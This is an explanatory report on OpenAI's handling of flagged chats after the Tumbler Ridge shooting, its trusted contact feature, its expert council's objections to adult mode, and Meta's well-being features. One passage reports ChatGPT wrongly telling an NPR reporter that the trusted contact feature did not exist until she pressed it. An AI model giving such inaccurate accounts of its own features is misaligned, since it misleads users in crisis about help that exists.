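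OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No ruling on the motions had been reported by 5 December.

Two days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had ordered that most of the chat logs be unsealed on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. The judge wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The plaintiffs say both that OpenAI failed to warn and that ChatGPT helped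 the shooter. The second accusation has no parallel in *Tarasoff*. The logs should show whether she named a target and what the reviewers could have known in June 2025.

### The people who read flagged conversations

OpenAI's software flags conversations that may break the company's rules, and trained staff then read them in context. The staff can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, but OpenAI has not said whether they can insist on a referral.

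*Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, described a small team that reviewed conversations about harming others. The reviewers were trained in the company's usage policies and could ban accounts. At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations. Its rules thus treated suicide differently from threats to others, as the law does for therapists, but a therapist with a suicidal patient must do more than suggest a helpline.

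The OpenAI team that reads users' chats appears far too small. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, a former worker, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, about 1.35 million of 900 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, an assumed figure, the work would take 225,000 hours a week, or more than 5,600 full-time staff. If software passed on only one case in a hundred, also an assumed figure, about 56 reviewers could manage, but the software would be making nearly all the decisions. A clinician who helps set the software's threshold probably affects more people than one who reads individual conversations.

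The speed of review matters as much as the numbers involved. A company can delay a ban for a few days, but a warning about someone who may die that night is urgent. A reviewer who reads the conversation days later may be unable to help, however good their judgement.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving these decisions to companies at all. He told Bond that nobody examines the safety systems except those who profit from the technology. He now co-directs a non-profit that studies AI risks, and he wants independent regulation. His criticism would still apply if OpenAI hired thousands more reviewers, because they would work for the company too.

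### Trusted contact

Clinicians often write a safety plan with a suicidal patient, listing warning signs, ways of coping, and people and services to call. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, turns one part of that plan into a product. OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that its physicians' network, its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and the American Psychological Association (APA) gave guidance. The APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, praised the idea of choosing someone in advance. OpenAI helps fund the APA's AI centre, so his praise is not independent evidence that the feature works.

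An adult user chooses one other adult, who must accept within a week. If software later detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then read the exchange, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that says suicide came up and asks them to check in. The message includes nothing from the conversation itself.

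The design addresses confidentiality because the user has agreed to the disclosure in advance, but it doesn't help someone who has not chosen a contact. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it is not an emergency service and does not work in shared business or university accounts. Warning the user first respects their autonomy, though someone determined to avoid help could then close the app. A therapist who saw a patient leave in that state could phone them or send help.

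For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how users learn about the feature. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users they asked, and it did not mention it when her colleague Megan Lim created a new account. When asked directly in voice mode, ChatGPT said it could not see such a feature and suggested that it might belong to another app, correcting itself only after Chatterjee insisted.

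OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicide. By then the user is already in distress. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said that ideally everyone would be offered it before an emergency. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who did set it up, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. People in focus groups she and her colleagues ran had asked for something like it. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others, and so may not want to name anyone. A clinician can work through that reluctance with a patient and help choose the right person, a process she thinks a chatbot cannot reproduce.

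For teenagers, OpenAI may instead alert a parent who has linked their account. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these alerts had failed. Even if clinicians designed a sensible alert, someone also has to check regularly that it arrives.

### The case against telling the police more often

Reporting more users to the police would probably catch some future attackers, but most of the people it affected would be harmless. People who plan attacks are so rare that even a good detector mostly flags someone else. If p is the share of users who are dangerous, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, then:

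share of alarms that are correct = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and the detector catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These three figures are invented. The right-hand column applies the same detector to suicide, using OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% instead of one in a million.

| Among 900 million weekly users | Planning an attack | Signs of suicidal planning or intent |
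|---|---|---|
| People the detector should find | 900 | 1,350,000 |
| Correct alarms | 810 | 1,215,000 |
| False alarms | about 900,000 | about 899,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.09% | 57% |

Fewer than one in a thousand alarms about violence would be correct. Human review helps a great deal but does not solve the problem. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false ones, they would refer about 729 dangerous people to the police each week, along with 9,000 harmless ones. In practice they might do worse, because they read the same words that set off the false alarms, such as a horror writer's questions.

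The table also helps explain why OpenAI might treat the two risks differently. Alarms about suicide would be right more often, and a mistaken message to a friend does much less damage than a mistaken visit from armed police. In the Washington Post's count of fatal shootings by American police since 2015, about a fifth of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI worried that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC, summarizes the Journal's reporting in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*.

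Users might also stop confiding in the chatbot. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment, and that violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing homicide rates across states as they adopted different laws, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. This is only one study, and other differences between the states could explain the result. Avoiding a chatbot is also different from avoiding treatment, because some people might turn to a friend or a doctor instead, though others, like Rottenberg, may have told nobody else.

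These objections apply most strongly to sending the software's alarms straight to the police. They are much weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, if the plaintiffs are right that investigators had read the conversations and judged the threat credible. Real threats must be far more common among users whom investigators have judged a credible threat than among all users. The police can also check things that a company cannot, such as earlier calls to the same address or guns in the home.

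Geist, a law professor, would rather companies publish more about their decisions than report more users. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, calls for a law requiring companies to report clear threats, with an independent body of experts to decide difficult cases. The article accepts that the law alone might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. The expert body might have, and OpenAI would not have controlled its decision. The body would need clinicians who understand how people talk about violence, and enough staff to answer within hours.

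The two proposals are compatible. To judge whether a threshold is too high, outsiders need to know how many accounts a company bans for violence, how many it reports and how often the police find a real danger. If OpenAI bans 50 accounts a year for credible threats against real people, it could easily report them all, but if it bans 50,000, the false alarms in the illustration become a serious objection.

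## Do companies follow their expert advisory boards?

Companies often take their advisory boards' suggestions about how a safeguard should work, but they seldom let a board stop a product that executives want. When a company does back down after its advisers object, it has usually faced other pressures to do so, such as investors' doubts, bad publicity or a technical problem. The fullest recent example is OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. All eight members of the company's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI reportedly opposed the plan in January 2026. OpenAI continued with the plan, then put it on hold indefinitely in March. Most public information about the objection and the hold comes from reports in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times rather than from the council or the company.

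### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists its eight members. David Bickham and Mathilde Cerioli study how technology affects children and teenagers. Munmun De Choudhury, David Mohr and Tracy Dennis-Tiwary work on technology for mental health. Robert Ross is a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation, and Sara Johansen is a Stanford psychiatrist. The members do not all assume that technology does harm, since the eighth, the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski, has published large studies that found only weak links between screen time and young people's well-being.

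The council's job was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on topics such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It did not promise to publish the council's advice or explain any disagreement with it. Some members had already advised the company informally on parental controls, including which ones to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says they made the messages to parents more caring in tone.

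ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* reports that, as the technology site Ars Technica pointed out, none of the council's eight members specialized in suicide prevention. The gap was strange because Adam Raine's parents were already suing OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI's separate network of physicians included people with experience of crisis intervention, but the company had set up the council, not this network, to advise on its broader approach to well-being.

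Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The post surprised his staff and frustrated some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The council had first met the week before. OpenAI's account of that meeting describes discussions of current work and of what well-being means, but does not mention erotica.

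The company had been moving in this direction before the council existed. In February 2025 it relaxed its written rules for its models to permit erotica in appropriate contexts, part of what it called a move away from "AI paternalism", as Fortune (2025) reported. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) recalls an August podcast in which Altman said he was proud that the company had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. He said such a feature would increase growth or revenue but conflict with OpenAI's long-term goals. But in October he defended the new plan as a matter of adults' freedom and compared it to the age limits on films. The investor Mark Cuban replied that he did not see how OpenAI could keep children out, and that nobody yet knew how addictive such chatbots could be.

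In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, by then called "adult mode". Members objected that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in an unhealthy way, and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes the council as voting unanimously, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning. Either way, the council could not bind the company, and OpenAI had told the members that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

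The objection about minors was easier to check. OpenAI relied on software that estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and at one point it classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, up to 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week could have gained access to erotica, though not all of them would have looked for it. Reducing that maximum to 100,000 through accuracy alone would have required an error rate of 0.1%. OpenAI could also have treated every doubtful case as a minor, but if this had wrongly restricted even 5% of some 800 million adults (a hypothetical rate), 40 million people would have had to prove their age. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

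The objection about dependence was harder to settle because OpenAI's trial with MIT had not shown whether heavy use causes dependence and was not designed to study erotica. The council was therefore making a clinical prediction with little direct evidence. Some employees similarly worried that users would become compulsive, drift towards more extreme material and neglect real relationships.

OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the launch again to work on things that mattered to more users, saying that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. On 26 March it confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely.

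### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI kept going after the council objected in January, so the council's advice was not enough by itself. Something else must have changed the company's decision by late March, or at least added to the council's case.

Engineering problems are one possible explanation for the hold. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing that training proved difficult. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when engineers used datasets with sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. A company can't responsibly launch a product in that state, whatever its advisers think. But companies usually respond to such problems by setting a later launch date, and OpenAI didn't set one. The errors in age prediction explain even less, because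 OpenAI was still defending the error rate as normal for the industry when it announced the hold.

Investors probably mattered more. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors wondered why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web wrote that this objection may have been decisive. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths, and had just told investors that such cases were among the main risks to its business. Investors had also seen users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, create sexual images of real people, some of them minors. Some regions banned Grok and xAI had to change it, according to TechSpot.

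Staff also objected, and some asked how erotica fitted OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that one senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times that people should have human connections and that AI should not replace friends or family. OpenAI had also dismissed an executive who opposed adult mode, but said the dismissal was unrelated to that opposition.

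At the same time, OpenAI was abandoning what it called "side quests" to concentrate on coding assistants and other tools for work. It closed Sora, its video app, in the same week. Sora was also within the council's remit, but none of the reports blames the council for its closure. Since OpenAI closed Sora without any reported objection from its advisers, it might well have dropped adult mode without one.

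The council may still deserve part of the credit. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided, and the council had raised similar concerns. It also said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", a gap that had not stopped the project in January but was a reason to wait by March. However, a company that wants to cancel a product for commercial reasons may find it convenient to cite its experts' concerns, so the similarity between OpenAI's explanation and the council's concerns is only modest evidence that the council influenced the decision.

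Publicity may also have helped. The Journal revealed the council's objection in March, after the latest delay and before the hold. Until then, OpenAI could disregard the advice with little risk. Afterwards, anyone who blamed adult mode for a death could have pointed out that the company's own advisers had predicted it. This would have worried investors and lawyers even if they had no opinion about emotional dependence.

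OpenAI put the plan on hold pending research, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that there had been internal talk of scrapping the project. In September 2026 there was still no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. No report of a revival had appeared by early December.

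OpenAI kept working with the council throughout. In late February, between the objection and the hold, it announced that the council was helping it develop its trusted contact feature. The advisers were therefore helping to build a safeguard while the company was overriding them on a product. By June 2026 the council's web page listed six members, without Johansen or Przybylski, and gave no reason for their absence. Johansen had joined the company by August, when OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) introduced her as head of mental health and well-being product policy. She presumably has more access to plans and data than she had as an adviser, but she now works for the company she used to advise.

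### Instagram's cosmetic surgery filters

Meta, which owns Instagram, faced a similar choice several years earlier. In October 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, including a popular one that drew a surgeon's marks on the user's face and others that gave users fuller lips or a smaller nose. Meta then consulted experts about whether to make the ban permanent. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer for a young woman suing Meta questioned its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about 18 experts who had raised concerns that such filters could harm teenage girls.

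In 2020 Zuckerberg decided to lift the ban. Meta would allow the filters but not recommend them. He testified that he had considered the experts' concerns but wanted to err on the side of letting people express themselves. According to a complaint Massachusetts filed in 2023, which quotes internal emails, he also wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing they were harmful. A vice president of product design wrote to him that she thought he was making the wrong decision. The state chose which emails to quote, but Zuckerberg's testimony agrees with the complaint on the main point, that he knew of the concerns and decided against a ban.

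News accounts of the trial disagree about whether the 18 people Zuckerberg overruled were Meta employees or outsiders. Neither group would have had the power to keep the ban, though employees would have known more about how people used the filters and outsiders would have risked less by opposing him.

The compromise responded to part of the advice, since fewer people see a filter that Instagram doesn't recommend. But filters could still spread when people notice them on a friend's post and tap to try them. Meta also says it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery, which is a narrower rule than banning filters that imitate its results.

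Zuckerberg's complaint about the lack of data would be more convincing if Meta had used the ban to collect some. It could have restored the filters for a random half of users and asked both groups how they felt about their appearance. Instagram had enough users for such a test, and the company asked similar questions when it hid likes.

Many of the filters disappeared in January 2025, when Meta closed the platform on which outside developers had made them. Meta described the closure as a change in its investment priorities, so the filters' disappearance does not show that it followed the experts' advice.

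### Four older boards

DeepMind Health's independent reviewers had better access than most outside advisers. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, was building an app called Streams to alert hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. In 2016 it appointed nine unpaid reviewers, including a kidney specialist and the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, to examine its whole health business in the public interest. They could question staff, spend a budget on their own investigations and publish an annual report.

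The reviewers used these powers for their first report, in July 2017, when they commissioned a security audit that found some weaknesses for DeepMind to fix. They also criticized how little the company had told the public about its work with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. That month the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had ruled that the trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. Both the reviewers and a regulator that could enforce its decisions had therefore found fault with the project, and DeepMind accepted that it had made mistakes.

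In their second report, in 2018, the reviewers urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet, Google's parent company, so that its promises to patients would last. A few months later, Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team. The reorganization also ended the review panel, which DeepMind said had suited a British business but would probably not suit a global one. The reviewers could publish whatever they found, but they couldn't prevent the reorganization.

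Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before it had met. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, and to publish a summary of their discussions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. When Google dissolved the council, it said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

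The council never gave Google any advice, so it is unknown whether Google would have followed it. In this case, the company's own staff had far more influence than its advisers. The case also shows how much a board depends on how the company chooses its members. Google picked them without any public process, so neither its employees nor outsiders had much reason to defend the council.

Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The members included specialists in law, technology and policing. Axon consulted them about products still in development, and they published reports of their conclusions. In June 2019 they recommended against face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not yet reliable enough and worked worse for some groups than others. Axon agreed the same day not to sell it for the time being.

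Axon gave up little by agreeing. It wasn't selling face recognition on its cameras, the technology made embarrassing mistakes, and a month earlier San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using it. Still, the board's report led the company to commit itself publicly, and it kept that commitment for several years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called this field research. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate.

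Most of the board had resigned long before that. In 2022 the members considered a drone armed with a Taser, which the police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. They voted eight to four against even a small trial. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, a much wider use than the one the board had just rejected. Nine of the 12 members resigned. Smith paused the project within days. He said he had meant to start a discussion and regretted that the members had left before he could answer their questions.

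The members' vote had not stopped Smith, but their departure was harder to ignore. It's impossible to say how much they contributed to the pause, because teachers, civil liberties groups and the press were also attacking the idea. Leaving also meant that the nine who had objected most strongly to the drone could no longer see the company's plans, even after Axon set up a new advisory body.

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. It had a committee of outside academics, some of them clinicians, to advise on how researchers could use its records ethically. The charity also gave Loris, a company it had helped create and partly owned, anonymized data from these conversations. Loris used what it learned to sell customer service software. Three days after Politico revealed the arrangement in January 2022, the charity stopped sharing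 data and asked Loris to delete what it held.

It is not publicly clear whether anyone consulted the academic committee about Loris, or what it advised. The charity's board of directors, which unlike an advisory board can bind the organization, approved the arrangement. danah boyd, a director who studies technology and society, wrote after Politico's report that she had voted for it and had been wrong. She had hoped that Loris would help pay for the service, but came to think that someone who texts a crisis line cannot meaningfully agree to terms of service that allow such uses. The board had the authority to reject the plan and included an expert on data ethics, yet it took press coverage and criticism from a federal regulator to end the arrangement.

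### When advice prevails

| Case | What the advisers said | What the organization did | What else pushed the same way as the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adult mode, 2026 | All eight reportedly opposed it | Continued, then put it on hold | Investors, staff, illegal content, age errors, lawsuits, a new strategy |
| Meta, surgery filters, 2019–20 | 18 experts raised concerns about harm | Ended the ban; allowed the filters without recommending them | Some executives |
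| DeepMind Health, 2017–18 | Be more open; entrench the separation from Alphabet | Accepted criticism on openness; moved the team to Google | On openness, a regulator's ruling; on separation, privacy campaigners |
| Google's council, 2019 | Nothing; it never met | Dissolved it | Not applicable |
| Axon, face recognition, 2019 | Don't put it on body cameras | Agreed, but began a field test in 2025 | Poor accuracy, a city ban, no existing sales to lose |
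| Axon, Taser drone, 2022 | Eight of 12 opposed a pilot | Announced a wider plan, then paused it | Resignations, public criticism |
| Crisis Text Line, 2022 | No known advice on Loris | Shared data, then stopped | Press coverage, a federal regulator |

The organizations followed advice most readily when they had little to lose by it. Axon could promise not to sell a product that didn't work well, and OpenAI could soften the wording of messages to parents without losing users. When executives wanted the product, as with the drone, the filters and adult mode, the advisers' opposition did not decide the outcome. No company in these cases gave up a working, profitable product solely because its advisory board asked it to. This is only a rough pattern, because there are few cases and the boards' quiet successes are mostly missing from the record.

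The advisers had more effect once the public knew what they thought. OpenAI's council and Axon's board both objected in private, and the companies retreated only after the disagreement became public. Axon's board members could speak for themselves, while the OpenAI council's view reached the public through the Journal. Advisers who must rely on a leak can't choose when it happens or correct the resulting account.

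Companies reasonably defend their freedom to disregard a board by saying that its advice is only one input and that executives have to answer for the trade-off. A psychologist on a council may know a great deal about attachment but little about what adults want from ChatGPT, what competitors offer or how well an age check could work. Experts in harm are likely to notice harm, and they lose nothing if a useful product never appears. Zuckerberg's point about self-expression and Altman's about adults' freedom also involve values, and a clinical qualification doesn't give anyone the final say on those. A binding board might also work less well than an advisory one, because companies would be tempted to appoint people who always agreed with them.

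The defence is weaker if outsiders can't hold the executives to account, which they can do only if they know that the trade-off took place, what the advisers said and why the company disagreed. In March 2026, OpenAI publicly explained why it was pausing adult mode, but not why it had carried on with it after January. Zuckerberg explained his decision on the filters in detail about six years after he made it, when a lawyer questioned him in front of a jury.

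## What could well-being teams change at social media companies?

Well-being teams at social media companies could usually get a safeguard built if users had to switch it on themselves, but found it much harder to make a safeguard the default when managers expected it to reduce use. Most of the detail concerns Instagram, because its owner, Meta, went to trial in Los Angeles, New Mexico, Tennessee and Oakland in 2026 over its products' effects on young people. Internal documents and sworn testimony from those trials are better evidence than the allegations in a complaint. But the plaintiffs chose many of the documents, and the Tennessee and Oakland cases settled before a court decided whose account was right.

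### The people on the team

The insiders who feature most in the court reports were engineers, designers and data scientists. George Volichenko had worked in marketing analytics and as a data scientist, according to Ortutay's *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (2026). He joined Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and left about 11 months later. Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and a consultant to the well-being team from 2019 to 2021, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. Francesco Fogu is Instagram's director of product design. Adam Mosseri, who has run Instagram since 2018, also started at the company as a designer.

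As far as is known, none of the four holds a clinical licence, so none could tell a manager that a clinician's professional code forbade a feature. The trials are therefore evidence of how Meta treated well-being specialists, but not of how it would have treated a psychiatrist.

Clinical terms still mattered in court. In Los Angeles in February, Mosseri distinguished "clinical addiction" from "problematic use", which he called real and described as spending too much time on Instagram, according to Good Morning America. The distinction has some basis, since the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis does not list social media addiction. But a teenager who can't stop scrolling at night loses sleep whether or not the behavior is called an addiction. Mosseri also testified that Instagram sometimes, but not always, tests new products for safety before releasing them.

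### Take a Break

Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021. The feature shows a message suggesting a pause to users who have scrolled for a set time. At first, users had to turn it on. Volichenko worked on it and on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications. He told the Oakland jury that he returned to Meta after seeing how excessive social media use affected people around him.

His team wanted the features on by default for teenagers but could not persuade Meta's leaders, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. The team then proposed turning them on by default only for the youngest users, when they joined Instagram at 13, but the leaders refused that too. Volichenko said there was "a lot of fear" of large declines in the core engagement metrics. Several levels of managers would have to report and explain any decline to their superiors.

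Volichenko was describing a fear of losses, and the court reports mention no experiment that measured them. Thirteen-year-olds who have just joined are a small share of Instagram's users, so a default for them could hardly have reduced total use much at first. Meta may have been thinking further ahead. The states showed the court a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". They also showed an internal study of children aged roughly 10 to 12. A lawyer for California said the study had found that the earlier a child starts using the app, the better for Meta.

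The internal figures for the optional features were low.

| Feature | Teenagers using it | Teenagers who knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| Take a Break | 1.8% | 33% |
| Quiet Mode | 8.7% | 44% |

SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* gives the usage figures. The awareness figures come from a company document that lawyers for the states showed the jury. Volichenko cited an even lower usage figure for Take a Break, 0.165% of teenage users. The two figures may come from different dates or ways of counting, but both are tiny.

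Parents heard a much more encouraging figure when Instagram launched the feature. Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on. Both figures can be true. If 20 of every 1,000 teenagers turn the reminders on and 18 keep them on, then 90% of those who tried the feature kept it, but only 1.8% of all the teenagers use it. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The states argued that parents needed that figure to judge whether the safeguard worked.

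Mosseri gave a different reason for the low take-up. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported his testimony that "most teens didn't want it" and that Instagram had gone ahead with it anyway. The awareness figures partly support him. If a third of teenagers knew about Take a Break and 1.8% used it, only about one in 18 of those who knew about it had it on. But teenagers who knew about a feature may still have struggled to find it in the settings, and Volichenko said that Quiet Mode, at least, was hard to find.

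Meta had also chosen not to promote the tools heavily. In a 2023 document, staff explained that the company set "a high bar on which users were targeted and how often", with long gaps between notifications about the tools, to "minimize ecosystem impact". "Ecosystem" probably refers to overall activity on Instagram, which would fit Volichenko's account of the core metrics. In another 2023 document, staff described relying on users to opt in as ineffective at reducing problematic use.

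Béjar testified that optional safeguards were "designed to fail" because most people never change a setting. In Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, he compares them to an air bag that the driver has to turn on before every trip. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the teams he worked with were full of qualified people and that none of the safety problems he had worked on had been solved. Meta's lawyer seemed to want to show the jury how hard the problems were. Béjar's answers also fit his view that the teams were capable but lacked support from leadership.

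Instagram turned Take a Break on by default in September 2024 as part of Teen Accounts, a set of protections for younger users. This was nearly three years after the feature launched and about a year after the states sued. Fogu said the well-being team had been "able to push through" Teen Accounts after presenting its case to Mosseri in 2023. A lawyer for the states pointed to the lawsuit instead. Both probably contributed. The team had the design ready, and by 2024 refusing would have been much riskier for Meta than two years earlier.

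Mosseri said that use of the feature had since "significantly improved", but turning a feature on by default guarantees that. A better test would be whether teenagers now spend less time on Instagram late at night or sleep more.

### Hidden like counts

In 2019 Instagram began an experiment called Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts, first in Canada and then for some users in several other countries. Users could still see the number of likes on their own posts. Instagram's staff hoped that people would compare themselves with others less if they could not see whose posts were more popular.

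Cunningham and colleagues reported that unfavourable comparisons fell by 2% and general well-being did not change. In another Meta survey, 21% of users aged 13 to 15 reported negative social comparison in a single week. A 2% reduction would lower that to about 20.6%, or four fewer teenagers in every thousand. That could still be worthwhile on an app with two billion daily users, but the effect was much smaller than the team had hoped.

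Hiding likes also made users interact less with posts and advertisements, according to internal documents that the New York Times described in 2021. In May that year, Instagram made the change optional and left the counts visible by default. It said publicly that some people had found hidden counts helpful, while others were annoyed because they used likes to see what was popular.

Documents leaked to the Wall Street Journal point to public image as another reason for launching the option. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that the experiment had not changed overall measures of well-being. While discussing how to present the findings to him, executives wrote that the press and parents would see a launch as a sign that Instagram cared about its users.

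The decision on likes is easier to defend than the refusal to turn on Take a Break for new 13-year-olds. Instagram ran a proper experiment on likes, found a small benefit and learned that users disagreed about the change. A clinician might still have asked to see separate results for the people most prone to comparing themselves with others, such as teenagers with eating disorders. If users treated the new option as they treated Take a Break, few turned it on.

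### TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest

TikTok's experience suggests that a default safeguard helps only if it is hard to ignore. In 2023, after consulting researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, TikTok gave every user under 18 a one-hour daily limit. Teenagers who reached the limit could enter a passcode and continue. NPR reported in 2024, citing a badly redacted complaint by Kentucky, that the tool had cut teenagers' average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust. TikTok replied that the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents.

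The specialists at TikTok had the default that Volichenko's team wanted, but it reduced the average teenager's use by only a minute and a half, or about 1.4%. Instagram's leaders may therefore have overestimated how much they would lose from a default reminder, and Volichenko's team may have overestimated how much it would help.

YouTube turned on its break and bedtime reminders for users aged 13 to 17 in August 2021, four months before Instagram launched Take a Break as an optional feature. It also turned off autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, for the same age group. Turning off autoplay is probably the stronger measure, because teenagers then have to choose to keep watching.

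Specialists also influenced what YouTube recommends. In 2023 the company began limiting repeated recommendations of certain videos to teenagers. These include videos that idealize particular body types or compare people's looks. YouTube credited an advisory committee of outside experts on children, including clinicians. The committee argued that a video that does little harm once may do more when a teenager sees many like it.

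Pinterest is the clearest case of specialists winning a safeguard and keeping it. In July 2021 it banned all weight-loss advertisements, with guidance from the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. The rule covers before-and-after testimonials and advertisements that idealize or disparage body types. Pinterest has not announced any loosening of the rule. The company lost some advertisers, but it could sell the same space to others, and the ban did not require anyone to spend less time on Pinterest. A safeguard that directly reduces use is harder to ask for. The specialists in both the Pinterest and YouTube cases were also outsiders, so neither case proves much about what employed clinicians could achieve.

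### Lawyers and the 2023 slides

Volichenko testified that when he worried about the low take-up of the safety tools, his manager told him not to and said the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". Ortutay's paraphrase says "primarily", but MLex quotes his testimony directly, so "partially" is the safer reading. The account relies on Volichenko's memory of what his manager said, though he told the jury that everything he saw at Meta supported the manager's statement.

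Meta's lawyers responded by questioning his commitment, establishing that he had seldom stayed at a company for more than two years. They also produced a 2023 email in which the well-being team described a new vision for protecting teenagers that looked beyond "near-term regulatory requirements". A team can sincerely try to help teenagers and also be useful to its employer's lawyers. In earlier trials, Meta had cited Take a Break as evidence that it took concrete steps against excessive use.

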